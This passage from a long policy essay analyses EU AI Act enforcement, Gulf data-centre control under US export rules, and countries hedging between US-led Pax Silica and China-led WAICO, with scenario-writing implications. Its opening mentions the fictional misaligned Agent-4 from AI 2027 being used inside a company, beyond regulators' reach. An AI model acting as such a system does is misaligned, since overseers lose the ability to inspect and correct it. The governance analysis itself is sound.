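This gap matters for *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain uses Agent-4, the misaligned system at the centre of the plot, inside the company for AI research. If the Act covers only models on the market, the EU has no clear legal way to inspect Agent-4. If it also covers serious risks from internal use, the Commission could demand information months before a whistleblower goes to the press. Scenario writers may therefore learn more about European power from the dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic than from the size of any fine.

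### Pressure from Washington

The Commission also has to consider the US government's response. Vice President Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That August, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies. The threat to restrict chip exports is particularly serious for Europe, which depends on American chips, although the United States also depends on ASML's machines.

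Leicht considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, according to Schwab and colleagues. The Omnibus partly supports this view, since the EU retreated. But European companies had also asked for a delay, and the EU kept the rules that matter most to the leading American developers. The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of gaining its powers. American pressure has not stopped the inquiries so far, but proposing a large fine or ordering a company to withdraw a model would be a harder test.

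American politics could also make enforcement easier. Uuk reports that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with American lawmakers, but expected progress to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had already promised to seek an international agreement despite Washington's opposition, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These efforts are separate from the Brussels effect, which works through companies and does not require American consent.

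### Whether other countries copy the rules

EU rules would have more influence if other large markets adopted them, because a developer would then lose more by staying out of all those markets. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules as of 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals, which contained 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

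Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, were binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, while ten of the jurisdictions had none of their own. Outside the EU, no AI developer had a binding duty to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions had an official body that could evaluate AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found.

Other countries have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk uses more readily than its rules for powerful models, and none has adopted the category of general-purpose AI models by name. South Korea comes closest, with a binding law that bases duties partly on training compute. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose severe risks. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's.

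Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about Korea. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings include such a requirement in Korea's law. Either way, at most one of the other jurisdictions has this requirement.

Efforts to copy the AI Act can stall, as one has in Chile. The government proposed a bill closely modelled on the Act, but companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills that would impose duties on AI providers, but have not passed them.

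An expert who reviewed the study's findings attributed Switzerland's lack of AI law to its reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If a developer makes its model safer worldwide to comply with the Act, the Swiss benefit without passing a law. The absence of similar laws in other countries is therefore weak evidence against the Brussels effect on companies. The Swiss government would still not automatically receive the incident reports that developers send to the AI Office, and it could not order a developer to change anything.

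These comparisons may make the EU look more exceptional than it is. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also recorded what legal texts require rather than what companies do. An expert told them that companies in Japan, for example, treat ministry guidance as an order even when it has no legal force.

### What the EU could change in a scenario

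The EU's power is most useful for making AI companies disclose information. An information request takes the EU little effort, doesn't deprive Europeans of a product, and is hard to refuse for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. The AI Office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers. In *AI 2027*, the British institute learns too little because OpenBrain defines deployment narrowly. A scenario could give the EU a legal right to ask about internal models and then explore what European officials would do with the answers.

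The EU can also block a model from the European market, but doing so hurts European users as well as the developer. The threat is more credible when the model has close substitutes than when hospitals and companies can't replace it. European safety requirements on testing or security could affect the rest of the world, since a developer would struggle to meet them for one market alone.

The EU has much less influence on the pace of development. The Act does not limit model size or the speed of research, and a company that withdraws from Europe can continue its research elsewhere. Suppose a developer's compute budget triples every year and European sales fund a fifth of it. Losing that fifth would set the developer back by ln(1/0.8)/ln 3 ≈ 0.2 years, or about two and a half months. The delay would be shorter if the developer could sell the freed compute to someone else. A few months could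 matter in a close race with China, but the leading developers would still move at nearly the same speed.

Enforcement is slow too. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. Five months after the Hugging Face incident, it had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, only eight months pass between China's theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote on Agent-4. In that time, the EU could probably obtain important information, but it would be unlikely to finish a case that forced OpenBrain to change course.

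## Whether computing power in the Gulf makes its hosts independent actors

The European Union tries to influence AI developers through its laws and its customers, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to host the data centres that developers need. Hosting enough compute might let the two Gulf governments bargain with Washington or decide who else gets to use powerful AI, but a country can hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips without having much control over how they are used.

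### What the Gulf has built

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI company G42 leads. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in May 2025 as a 5,000-megawatt (MW) site, the largest of its kind outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Its first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1,000 MW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

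By early December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of the UAE–US AI campus and was about to deliver a separate 100 MW site in Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the two buildings were only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. So 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity had been built, and probably none of it was in regular service.

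In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6,000 MW of data center capacity and says that work is on schedule. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 million per megawatt, Humain's plan would cost about $180 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 MW.

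| Project | Stage in late 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 200 MW built, in commissioning | 1,000 MW |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | Plans under revision | 4,000 MW |
| Khazna's site in Ajman | Close to delivery | 100 MW |
| Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia | Under way, raising money | Over 6,000 MW |

The planned capacity equals more than a third of the roughly 30,000 MW of AI data centres that existed worldwide at the start of 2026. The finished part is much smaller, but 200 MW could still run some 140,000 Nvidia H100s, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling. Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

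A preliminary agreement in 2025 allowed the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The first batch had arrived by July 2026. That month, the US government dropped the licence requirement for a short list of buyers.

Gulf investors also own stakes in AI developers. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX controls neither company. Its stakes let the UAE share in the profits of frontier AI, but they are weak evidence that the UAE could change how either company trains or releases a model.

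### Four kinds of control over one site

People often ask who controls a data centre as if there were one answer. For Stargate UAE there are at least four:

| Kind of control | Who has it at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Ownership | G42, which leads the project |
| Land | The UAE |
| Chips and software | Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and other American suppliers |
| Choice of customers | OpenAI and Oracle as operators, with G42, within American rules |

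Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so ownership by the company is close to state control. He could delay the next phase or withhold money from it. But the owner of a data center can't make replacements for its Nvidia chips, which lose value quickly as better ones appear.

Because the UAE controls the land, its most drastic option is to cut the electricity or send police into the buildings. No American official could stop this by withholding a permit. But the computers would then be useless to everyone, including the UAE, unless it could run them without its American partners. The site is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, so a hostile seizure would endanger the alliance that protects the country.

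Control over chips and software works more slowly. If Washington stopped chip exports tomorrow, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. OpenAI could cut off access to its newest models much sooner, but the UAE could still run open-weight models on any computers it had taken over.

When compute is scarce, the power to choose customers is probably the most valuable one, and the UAE has to share it. Larry Ellison of Oracle has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). G42 would need the operators' cooperation to sell the operators' models, and it would need American permission to sell to some buyers.

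### The case that the Gulf has leverage

The Gulf offers developers electricity, money and fast construction. *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project* (Nagraj, 2026) describes one example, in which the Emirati energy company Masdar combines 5,200 MW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If the panels average a quarter of their peak output, they would produce about 1,300 MW, a little more than Stargate UAE needs. The batteries could run the cluster for 19 hours.

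Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. It would need about four projects of Masdar's size, and the same batteries could power it for less than four hours. The UAE can probably meet this demand, but its spare energy is limited.

Its construction has been fast, but not exceptionally so. Work began in 2025, and the first 200 MW was ready for testing by December 2026. By comparison, Horinger's buildings took about two years to reach full operation.

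What the UAE has obtained from Washington is better evidence of leverage. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two restrictive country groups and into A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment, which includes NATO members and other allies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export-control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel aren't in A:5.

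The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion, reasons that had little to do with data centres. The UAE seems to have obtained chips in return for military cooperation and money, the kind of exchange that Baldwin thought difficult.

Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the rule corrupt and suspects that business dealings with President Trump's family influenced it. She says the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the family. CNBC finds no evidence in the rule itself that these dealings influenced it. If they did, the UAE's influence would be much less secure, because it would depend on who was president.

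A government can also gain bargaining power from its ties to China by offering to cut them. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Washington would have had less reason to offer a deal to a country with no alternative. But a government can use this concession only once, unless it can credibly threaten to restore the ties.

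### The case that it is an extension of American power

The July rule requires BIS to approve each recipient by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, which makes it much narrower than some reports of licence-free chips for the UAE suggested. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* reports that only two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, were on the list. Government agencies qualify, including the defence ministry, but state-owned corporations don't. BIS promised MGX only a favourable review of its applications.

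Even G42's approval is temporary. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a condition that ties G42's and Core42's eligibility to their becoming "U.S. companies" by April 2027. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* adds that their approval expires automatically that month unless BIS acts. G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, therefore has to become a U.S. company to keep its easiest route to American chips.

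This deadline is a useful test of the two positions. If G42 becomes an American company on Washington's terms, Stargate UAE will look more like a foreign branch of the American AI industry. If G42 stays Emirati and BIS extends its approval anyway, the UAE will have refused something Washington wanted without being penalized. An extension that Washington was happy to grant would be much weaker evidence that the UAE can act independently.

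American law also limits who can own chips inside the UAE. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced AI chips even if it wants to install them in Abu Dhabi, according to Mondaq's summary of guidance that BIS issued in May 2026.

The UAE has also sided with the US in diplomacy. It and Qatar joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, in January 2026, and Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* links to coverage of the UAE's part in a later summit. But bloc membership is weaker evidence of alignment than the chip rules, because a Gulf state that joined WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in July 2026, would still need American permission to buy from Nvidia.

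### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get round American chip controls by renting, in other countries, the top Nvidia chips they couldn't import. BIS had concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Gulf data centre could therefore have served Chinese customers without an American licence to do so, although the UAE had itself promised to cut AI ties with China.

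The new rule regulates the sale of chips and still doesn't treat renting them out as an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, so the UAE's place in A:5 does not exempt the country.

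"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. These would use about 1 MW, half a per cent of the power available in the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still rent enough computing power to run a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model.

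Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule closes two loopholes. An operator can't divide a Chinese customer's work among several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. It also can't import chips for local customers and later switch them to Chinese customers, because the rule covers resales and transfers within the country that involve such a change of use.

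Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is effective because a data centre needs new chips every few years, so Washington can make Gulf owners think carefully about their customers without switching off any of their computers.

The rule's main effect on a host is to give Washington the final decision on Chinese business. The UAE can still want that business and Washington can still approve it, but the UAE can no longer use it as a bargaining chip without asking Washington first. The rule still allows sales to Indian, African or European customers, so an Emirati company could build a large export trade in AI services without helping China.

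The rule may even give the UAE an advantage over other hosts. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Singapore was Low's model of a neutral hub, and the UAE's approved companies now have easier access to chips than Singapore's own companies do. However, BIS was accepting comments on the rule until January 2027 and could still change it. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about past deployments open to challenge.

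### Exposure to war

The Gulf's data centres are within range of Iranian missiles. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

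The evidence about Stargate UAE is less direct. In April, Iran's armed forces warned in a video that the site could be a target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, a base Iran attacked during the war. Reuters reports no damage to the site.

Six people also told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the campus. The first phase would continue with extra protection, and the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground or inside mountains. The designers are adding interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 replied only that work was going as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details. That is compatible with the six people's account, in which construction of the first phase continues.

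The war both strengthens and weakens the UAE's leverage. Washington valued the UAE's help against Iran enough to cite it in an export rule, but the UAE now needs American protection more. Spreading the data centres out makes them harder to destroy in one attack, but it does not help the UAE serve large Chinese customers, because the November rule counts networked sites together.

The attacks also show that a country outside the AI race can disrupt it. Iran develops no frontier models, yet it disabled commercial data centres and apparently forced one of the largest AI projects outside the United States to change its plans. A scenario that places much of the world's compute in the Gulf should give Iran the same option of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* gives rival AI powers.

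### What a Gulf state could do in a scenario

The UAE could delay a project on its own by withholding power, money or permits. The effect today would be slight, because 200 MW is under 1 per cent of the world's AI capacity. If developers came to rely on the full campus, the threat would matter much more to OpenAI and Oracle, which would have to find the power elsewhere. A delay is also easier to get away with than a refusal, since large building projects often run late for innocent reasons.

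Reselling computing power is the most realistic way for a Gulf state to change the plot. When American companies halve Europe's allocation in *Europe 2031*, European governments could try to buy capacity in Abu Dhabi. Their success would depend on how much G42 could sell without its American partners, and on whether Washington extended its November rule from Chinese customers to others. A writer could plausibly have Washington allow the sales in exchange for Emirati investment.

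A Gulf government could threaten to switch to Chinese suppliers, but would struggle to do so on a large scale. Replacing 140,000 H100s would take around 187,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which is far more than Horinger has, and Chinese companies are short of them. The threat would be more credible if Huawei's output grew quickly, or if the Gulf needed only enough compute to run existing models.

A plan to limit AI, like Barnett's, would need to include any Gulf state with hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a state could refuse to join until it got something in return, such as guaranteed access to safe models. If Washington and Beijing both supported the limit, the state would struggle to refuse for long, because it would lose access to new chips and put its American protection at risk.

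A refusal would be much more dangerous if one of the leading powers quietly welcomed it. An American company facing strict limits at home might move its training to Abu Dhabi with the UAE's consent, while officials in Washington ignored the move. China would then have to decide whether to accuse the UAE or the United States of breaking the agreement, and inspectors would need the UAE's permission to find out what the computers were doing.

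## Whether India and other states can avoid choosing a side

The UAE obtained American chips partly by promising to cut its AI ties with China. Many other governments would prefer to buy American chips and run Chinese models without promising either country anything. That became harder in 2026, when the United States and China each gathered partners into a formal group and American officials began to warn that a country could not belong to both.

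### How the two blocs formed

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and models. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Australia. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence institute, counts 25 signatories. In June 2026, 35 countries signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement". Some belong to Pax Silica, and the rest have said they want to align their AI work with Washington, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News.

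China proposed its own AI organisation in July 2025, but no country publicly joined for a year. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

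*US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan alarmed Washington by joining both groups within about three weeks. In August, Reuters saw an undated State Department draft of a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that a country cannot combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that an American official told Reuters "you can't have it both ways".

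It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter, but by late October it was taking much the same position in public. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes the department as saying that countries "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision of AI cannot be trusted partners. This wording leaves more room for interpretation than the draft did. A country that belonged to WAICO but did little there might still qualify, while one that worked closely with China without joining might be excluded.

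By these counts, 62 countries belong to at least one of the two groups and only Kazakhstan belongs to both. Roughly 130 of the 193 members of the United Nations belong to neither, so the division is less sharp than the small overlap suggests. The overlap in July can't have been small because of the American warning, since Reuters reported the draft a month after WAICO's founding. Most governments that wanted to join one group probably had little interest in the other.

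### What Washington and Beijing say the blocs are for

The United States presents Pax Silica as a matter of security. Ten of its members, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the State Department's argument that no country can secure the foundations of advanced AI alone, and that relying too heavily on a few suppliers leaves countries open to coercion. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They call themselves "aligned partners" acting in defence of their peoples' "prosperity and independence".

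The Chinese government emphasizes each country's right to choose. President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", with no country performing solo. A week later, China's position paper for a UN meeting called on states to respect one another's "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to choose its own path in technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, another state newspaper, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicts that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make American companies lose customers.

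Each account is partly true. China dominates the supply of critical raw materials, so American worries about dependence are reasonable. But Reuters also reports that Washington hopes to deprive China of resources for the AI race, which the declaration's signatories did not mention. The Chinese complaint about costs has some support. Qi and Yin cite a Wall Street Journal report that Apple has been testing Chinese memory chips during a severe shortage, although the US Commerce Secretary says the administration doesn't want Apple to buy them.

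The two governments also have different things to offer. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) observes that China was behind in both compute and models, so it could not realistically ration access to them as the United States could, and openness was its best offer. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds, in the Associated Press report, that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. China's respect for other countries' choices also has limits, as its decrees against obeying foreign sanctions show.

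### Why it can pay to stay undecided

A government that hedges can benefit from working with both rivals. Suppose a country gains benefits worth 5 from working with the United States and 4 from working with China, for a total of 9. If Washington makes it choose and neither rival changes its offer, it keeps only the 5 from the United States.

A forced choice may, however, start an auction. If China would pay up to 7 to have the country to itself, Washington must offer slightly more than 7 to win, which leaves the country only slightly worse off than when it had both partners. But once the country has let its Chinese ties lapse, going back might cost it 3, so Washington can cut its contribution to just over 7 − 3 = 4 without driving it away. A country's bargaining power therefore depends on the rival's best offer minus the cost of switching, and that cost tends to rise the longer the country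 stays with one side.

This gives governments a reason to hedge even when they know which power they prefer. It also suggests that a country should get long-term guarantees before it commits, because it will probably never have as much bargaining power again.

The calculation assumes that both rivals keep bidding, but they may not. A supplier may withhold its best technology from a country it doesn't trust, so hedging could reduce the American 5 as well as add the Chinese 4. A country that sells something common also has less bargaining power, because the bidders can buy it elsewhere.

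AI Frontiers expects the room for hedging to depend on how the leading powers come to see AI. If they treat it mainly as a weapon, they will share their best models and chips only with a trusted circle, and other countries will have to pick a patron. If they treat it more like oil, they will want customers, and a country with something to sell can bargain with both. The hardest case is a mixture, in which the United States restricts access to the best AI while China offers cheaper, slightly worse AI to almost anyone. A country that accepts China's offer may regret it if the restricted models turn out to be essential.

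The situation in 2026 is closest to this mixture. A government can download Chinese open-weight models without choosing a side, but it has much less freedom with chips. In a fast takeoff, countries might also have to choose before they finish bargaining.

### Two Cold War precedents

India, Egypt, Yugoslavia, Indonesia and Ghana led the creation of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose first summit met in Belgrade in 1961. Its members refused to join either superpower's military alliance. Most still took aid and weapons from one superpower or both, and some benefited greatly.

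India took help from both sides of the Cold War to build its steel industry. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to build a steelworks at Bhilai. West German companies were building another at Rourkela, and a British group soon began a third at Durgapur. When India wanted a fourth at Bokaro, the American Congress objected to financing a state-owned plant. India withdrew its request in 1963, and the Soviet Union built the plant instead. American opposition delayed the project somewhat, but India didn't have to give it up or change its policy.

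Cambodia tried a similar approach and failed. Prince Norodom Sihanouk took aid from the United States, China and the Soviet Union in the 1950s, then renounced American aid in 1963 and broke off relations two years later. He expected the communists to win in Vietnam, and he let North Vietnamese troops use Cambodian territory. The United States began secretly bombing their bases in 1969. In 1970 Sihanouk's government overthrew him while he was abroad, and the country fell into a civil war that brought the Khmer Rouge to power.

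India was too large for either superpower to ignore, and neither was fighting a war on India's borders. Cambodia was small, and its territory mattered to a war already in progress. Sihanouk also broke with one of the two powers courting him before the other had guaranteed his safety. The comparison suggests that hedging works better for a country that both rivals want as a partner than for one whose territory either of them needs urgently.

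In the 1950s, a country could accept a Soviet steelworks and a German one without either supplier minding much. Accepting AI projects from both the United States and China is harder, because American chip exporters now have to consider who will use their chips, and the US government worries that Chinese equipment nearby could expose American technology.

### Has India chosen?

India has much that American AI companies want, including over 1.4 billion people and one of the world's largest software engineering workforces, but it lacks much of what it would need to compete with them. At the end of 2025, the government counted about 38,000 AI chips in the pool it subsidises for Indian researchers and companies, while Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Indian companies such as Sarvam AI train models for the country's many languages, but none has a model at the frontier.

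India depends on the United States for chips, which became clear when the diffusion framework put it in the second tier. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi, and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. It has not joined WAICO. Based on these decisions, India appears to have chosen the American side.

But India promised very little in San Francisco. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), from an Indian news site, points out that the declaration doesn't list prohibited suppliers or mention China. India received little in return, with no investment, no manufacturing contract and no automatic access to controlled technology. It also remains in BRICS with China and Russia, and Russia has long been one of its main arms suppliers.

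India's caution about China also predates Pax Silica. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in June 2020, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps within weeks. India would probably have kept Chinese companies out of sensitive networks without American pressure. A thaw between Delhi and Beijing could therefore loosen India's commitment to Pax Silica even if American policy stayed the same.

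Even so, India has not shut out Chinese AI altogether. In January 2025 its technology minister announced plans to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, a low-risk hedge that would give the company no access to users' data.

Even under non-alignment, India leaned towards whichever power was more useful against its nearest threat. It asked the United States for military help after China attacked in 1962, and signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. Its AI policy looks similar. India has sided with the United States on supply chains, mainly because both distrust China, but it still hedges against depending on the United States.

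A direct American demand would test whether India can avoid choosing a side. If the United States asked India to keep Chinese open-weight models out of public services, and India refused without losing access to chips, its independence would be real. If India agreed quickly, a two-power scenario could reasonably treat it as part of the American side.

### Kazakhstan and Indonesia

Kazakhstan has gone further than India by joining both groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. In July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference and spoke second. Tokayev said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. Joining both groups fits what Kazakhstan calls its multi-vector foreign policy, a long-standing practice of maintaining practical relations with competing powers.

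Kazakhstan can bargain mainly because of its minerals. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Only Canada supplied more. Kazakhstan becomes a more useful partner as data centres increase the demand for electricity. But its influence isn't comparable to that of the Netherlands or Taiwan, because uranium affects AI slowly and indirectly. Power companies usually hold stocks of fuel and can find other sellers, given time.

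The United States has more immediate influence over Kazakhstan. Both of the country's national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first was late because it had to wait for an American export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models are built on open-weight models from Meta. Kazakhstan has also signed agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a planned $10 billion site at Ekibastuz with 100,000 AI chips. The minister hopes to open 186 MW of capacity there in 2027, which would nearly match the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

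China is also important to Kazakhstan as a neighbour and an investor. Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, and Chinese companies supply parts of the country's digital infrastructure. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat at Harvard, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging", but described Kazakhstan's position as "very precarious". Her assessment seems right, because the country was still in both groups in late October but its largest AI project depends on one of them.

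Indonesia is another of the "swing countries" that the Associated Press describes. It mines more than half of the world's nickel, which is used in batteries and steel, and Chinese companies own much of its refining capacity. The United States also wants access, and in a July 2025 trade framework Indonesia promised to lift restrictions on exporting critical minerals to America. For now, both powers have reasons to keep making offers. Indonesia's bargaining power in AI is still limited, because nickel is useful to data centres and the power grid but isn't a bottleneck in making chips. Its nickel did not prevent the American chip rule of November 2026 from adding new licence requirements for Indonesia.

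### Brazil and dependence through contracts

Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, faces the same new licence requirements for American chips. Its membership in the Chinese-led group may not be the reason, since Singapore, a Pax Silica member, faces them too.

Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, an essay on Latin America by Guilherme Schneider, suggests that Brazil could become a regional centre for models trained in Portuguese and adapted to local law. Brazil could also lead coalitions on subjects such as AI in farming or health, without joining a camp on everything else. This is a plausible plan for using AI well, though it would give Brazil little say over what the leading developers do.

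Schneider's more useful point is that countries can lose their freedom through ordinary purchases. Schneider imagines a Latin American government that buys cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software from a Chinese or Western consortium, with a generous loan. The police come to rely on the system. When citizens ask how often it makes mistakes, officials answer that the code is a trade secret, and they can't press the vendor without endangering the loan and future updates. Although the government never chose a side, it would now find it very expensive to leave the one its vendor belongs to.

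Each contract adds to the switching cost in the earlier calculation. A country might belong to both blocs and still have lost most of its bargaining power. Storing its own data and buying systems it can replace might keep a country's options open even if it belongs to only one bloc.

### Whether membership binds anyone

Reuters describes Pax Silica as non-binding. The San Francisco Declaration moves towards joint action. It proposes five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security, and calls on members to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology more strictly, though members decide how to do so. WAICO is more formal because it rests on an intergovernmental agreement, but The Times of Central Asia treats Kazakhstan's commitments under it as an open question.

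Members of the American group have also received little money so far. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project to verify cargo, starting in Panama, may receive up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of zero. Even the full $250 million would be a fortieth of the planned cost of Kazakhstan's data centres.

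China's best-documented offer is small too. It has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. If all of them went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get an average of about 27 a year. Membership may still give a country a say in setting standards, which Kazakhstan says it wants, and improve its relations with Beijing.

Membership can also provoke opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people have protested in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A Philippine government might therefore struggle to keep its promises to Washington even if it wanted to. Few AI scenarios allow for this, because they rarely show domestic politics outside the two leading countries.

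Singapore offers the clearest evidence that joining a bloc doesn't determine a country's access to AI. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later the American rule on remote access made it harder for Singapore to get chips. The UAE signed too, but its easier access came from the separate American decision in July.

Washington has little need to make Pax Silica legally binding, because it can already punish or reward a country through chip licences. A country that left the group might face no penalty under the declaration but still lose its data centre. Kazakhstan's case should show whether the United States will use this power to force countries to choose a side. If the chips for Ekibastuz arrive while Kazakhstan remains an active member of WAICO, countries will have good reason to keep hedging. If American officials hold up the licences until Kazakhstan leaves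 WAICO, they will have put the draft letter's warning into practice, whether or not the letter was sent.

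## Whether middle powers can act together

The US government can withhold AI models as well as chips, and in June 2026 it withheld two of the best models from both allies and rivals. The cut-off lasted only 18 days, but it gave *AI middle powers* a practical reason to consider acting together. These are countries that host no frontier developer but have something the leading countries need.

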